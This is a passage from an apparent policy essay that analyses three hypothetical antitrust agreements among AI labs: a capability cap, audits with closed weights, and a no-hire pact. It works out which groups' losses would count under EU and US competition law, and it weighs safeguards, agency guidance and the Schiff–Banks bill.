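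The no-elimination condition is a bigger obstacle to Agreement B than to Agreement A. Under A, the labs can point to open-weight models as surviving competition, but under B they and the cloud providers have agreed not to serve those models. Customers could still run them on their own machines, but how much competition that preserved would depend on how many had machines powerful enough. If few did, the labs and cloud providers would decide who could enter the market, much as FIFA and UEFA did in football.

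Hua and Belfield warned that companies could skew publication rules against a rival or a newcomer, because the line between dangerous and harmless research is unclear. If an authority found that the companies had planned this, it could treat the agreement as a restriction by object. If it found only that the rule was sincere but excessive, the companies could try the public-interest exception, which has no fair-share requirement, especially if they had adopted the rule through an industry association.

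### Agreement C: limits on hiring

In the third agreement, the labs promise not to hire one another's researchers until 12 months after they leave, so that the researchers don't take secrets about how to build or steal a model to a rival lab. Four thousand researchers each lose €50,000 a year in pay, or €200m in total. The 50 million subscribers lose nothing, and better security is worth €1 a year to each of them.

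If the consumers are the people who use the models, the agreement meets the fair-share condition by €50m, and the researchers' loss does not count. If the Commission's same-market rule applied strictly, the subscribers' gain would not count either, and the agreement would fail because no benefit would count.

The no-hire agreement should fail anyway, because the labs have milder options. They could restrict who can copy a model's weights, enforce confidentiality agreements, or pay departing researchers to stay at home for a few months. Paid leave would also put the cost on the labs. A no-hire agreement does little to prevent theft, since someone can copy a file without changing jobs. The no-elimination condition could also catch the agreement, if it covers competition for researchers and few other employers need their skills.

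Smaller labs outside the agreement might gain from it. A researcher who can't move from one leading lab to another is more likely to join a start-up. But a researcher who thought her employer was reckless would find it harder to leave for a more careful competitor, and the resulting loss of safety could harm people who had never used an AI model.

### Which losses would count

| Group | A: cap on gains | B: audits and closed weights | C: hiring limits |
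|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | Gains and losses count | Gains and losses count | Gains count |
| People who use open-weight models | Probably lose little | Losses count, but others' gains can offset them | Probably lose nothing |
| Open-weight developers | May catch up | Lost income does not count | May hire more easily |
| Smaller labs | May catch up | Audit costs do not count | May hire more easily |
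| Labs' staff | Lower pay would not count | Lower pay would not count | The €200m loss does not count |
| Data and content suppliers | Lost sales do not count | Lower prices do not count | Probably lose nothing |
| People who use no AI models | Gains and losses do not count | Gains and losses do not count | Gains and losses do not count |

Content suppliers lose under Agreement B because there are fewer bidders for their work. Suppose a newspaper's archive is worth €10m to a leading lab, and an open-weight developer would pay €6m for it if the talks failed. If the newspaper and the lab split the difference, the price is €8m. If the open-weight developer closes and the next-best offer is €2m, the price falls to €6m. The newspaper's €2m loss does not count under the fair-share condition, though the lab could try to present its €2m saving as an efficiency.

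### American courts might not hear the safety argument

An American court might never reach the calculation for Agreement A. It could condemn the cap outright as a limit on output or, following the engineers' case, refuse to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. The cap would then be unlawful whether it reduced the yearly chance of disaster by half a percentage point or by ten. Leniency from the federal agencies would not remove this risk because, as Felstead points out, it does not bind state attorneys general.

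This approach suits subscribers such as those in *Buist*, who would not have to prove that faster progress was safe. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the alleged slowdown may have harmed them. The approach would also let researchers challenge Agreement C without showing any harm to users. An open-weight developer could sue over Agreement B for its own lost profits, but if it had no profits, triple damages would give it little, and an order to stop the boycott would be worth more to it.

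The drawback is that an American court may leave out the whole safety benefit (up to €4bn a year in the table for Agreement A). A European court would at least hear evidence of that benefit, but would count only the users' share and ignore most outsiders' losses.

### Safeguards for people outside the agreement

**Open membership.** According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members, and SpaceXAI does not belong either. Hua and Belfield would allow a standards body to require technical competence, but if it had to limit its numbers, they would want it to represent excluded interests collectively. Under Agreement B, membership would give small labs and open-weight developers a say in the audit, though the large labs could still outvote them unless independent experts made the decision. Under Agreement A, open membership could do harm,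 because each developer that joined the cap would leave one fewer competitor outside it.

If the four leading labs and the small lab split their combined €25m audit bill by number of subscribers, each would pay about 50 cents a subscriber, and the small lab's bill would fall from €5m to about €50,000. The large labs might fairly object to paying for hopeless applications, but a modest deposit could discourage these. Sharing the cost would not help open-weight developers, because their weights would still be open.

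Before an agreement started, its members could publish a loss account, an estimate of the gains and losses for each group in the table above, checked by an outside economist. This would not change the fair-share test, but it would show the researchers' €200m loss to the authority and potential claimants. It would also make it harder to count a saving while ignoring the corresponding loss to a supplier. The members would have an incentive to underestimate the losses, so the affected groups should be able to reply. The account could also create a competition problem, because detailed forecasts of pay or release dates would reveal the labs' plans to one another. An independent body could collect those details and publish only the totals.

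A time limit works well for Agreements A and C, because subscribers and researchers stop losing out soon after the restriction ends. In the example with independent Chinese competitors, the cap loses much of its value after about ten months, which would be a sensible time to review it. A time limit helps much less with Agreement B. A small lab that closes in the first year won't reopen when the agreement expires, so someone needs to examine that agreement before it takes effect.

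### Guidance instead of an exemption

These safeguards need a place in competition law. In the United States, they could go into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines in late 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into what should replace them. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts, in *The Prompt*, what the new version should address. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those who urged the agencies to cover AI security, according to Just Security.

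In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, reasoning that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. A third objected even to weighing safety against lost competition, because officials might then have to consider many other social aims. The experts' experience was in antitrust law, so their answers are better evidence about the law than about how urgent the danger is.

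Guidance is easier to change than a statute, which matters in a fast-moving field. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. The agencies could say they will look more favourably on a safety agreement if its members have scaled the costs, set an end date and published a loss account. But guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit like *Buist* or a claim under state law.

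The Schiff–Banks bill would give companies firmer protection. It would let them share information, assist one another and coordinate delays to address listed serious risks, such as help with biological weapons and theft by China or Russia. According to Just Security, whose contributors helped develop the proposal, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

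The bill would probably not protect Agreement A as written, because the cap also delays harmless improvements. Agreements B and C are even less likely to qualify, since neither a permanent refusal to serve a model nor a limit on hiring is a delay or an exchange of information. The bill's narrow scope therefore gives outsiders some protection. But if a joint delay was sincere and reduced a listed risk, a smaller lab's losses would not disqualify it, however large they were.

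### When safeguards cost time

The best argument against adding safeguards is that they could delay the response to an urgent danger. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a competitor's model may need to warn the competitor that day. In-house lawyers already make this difficult, and a requirement to estimate the effect on seven groups would give them another reason to say no. The procedure is meant to protect start-ups, but it could keep them out of the cooperation because they have fewer lawyers.

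Official advice is often slow as well. Some of the Chamber's experts recommended asking the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion, but Just Security says this often takes months. If the leading labs are only four to six months ahead, a three-month review would use at least half that lead. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. After the agencies issued guidance on sharing cybersecurity information in April 2014, Congress took 20 months to pass a law.

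The argument is strongest for warnings, which exclude no one. A lab that tells every affected developer about a flaw should not need a loss account or an expiry date. The argument is much weaker for Agreement B, which would reshape the market for years, and weaker still for Agreement C, because the labs can tighten their own security the same day.

A joint delay in releasing a dangerous model falls somewhere in between. The labs could start it at once, notify the authority the same day, and publish a loss account within 30 days. The delay would end after 90 days unless the authority extended it. If Agreement A lasted only 90 days, subscribers would lose about €300m. An authority might reasonably accept that risk on evidence too weak to justify a permanent cap.

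Some release delays would also hurt developers that learn from the leading labs' models. If the labs first released a model only to trusted customers, a company that used deceptive accounts to distil their models would lose access it had no right to. A small lab or hospital that wanted to buy ordinary access would have a better complaint. The labs could address it by choosing the first customers under published criteria that did not favour their own partners.
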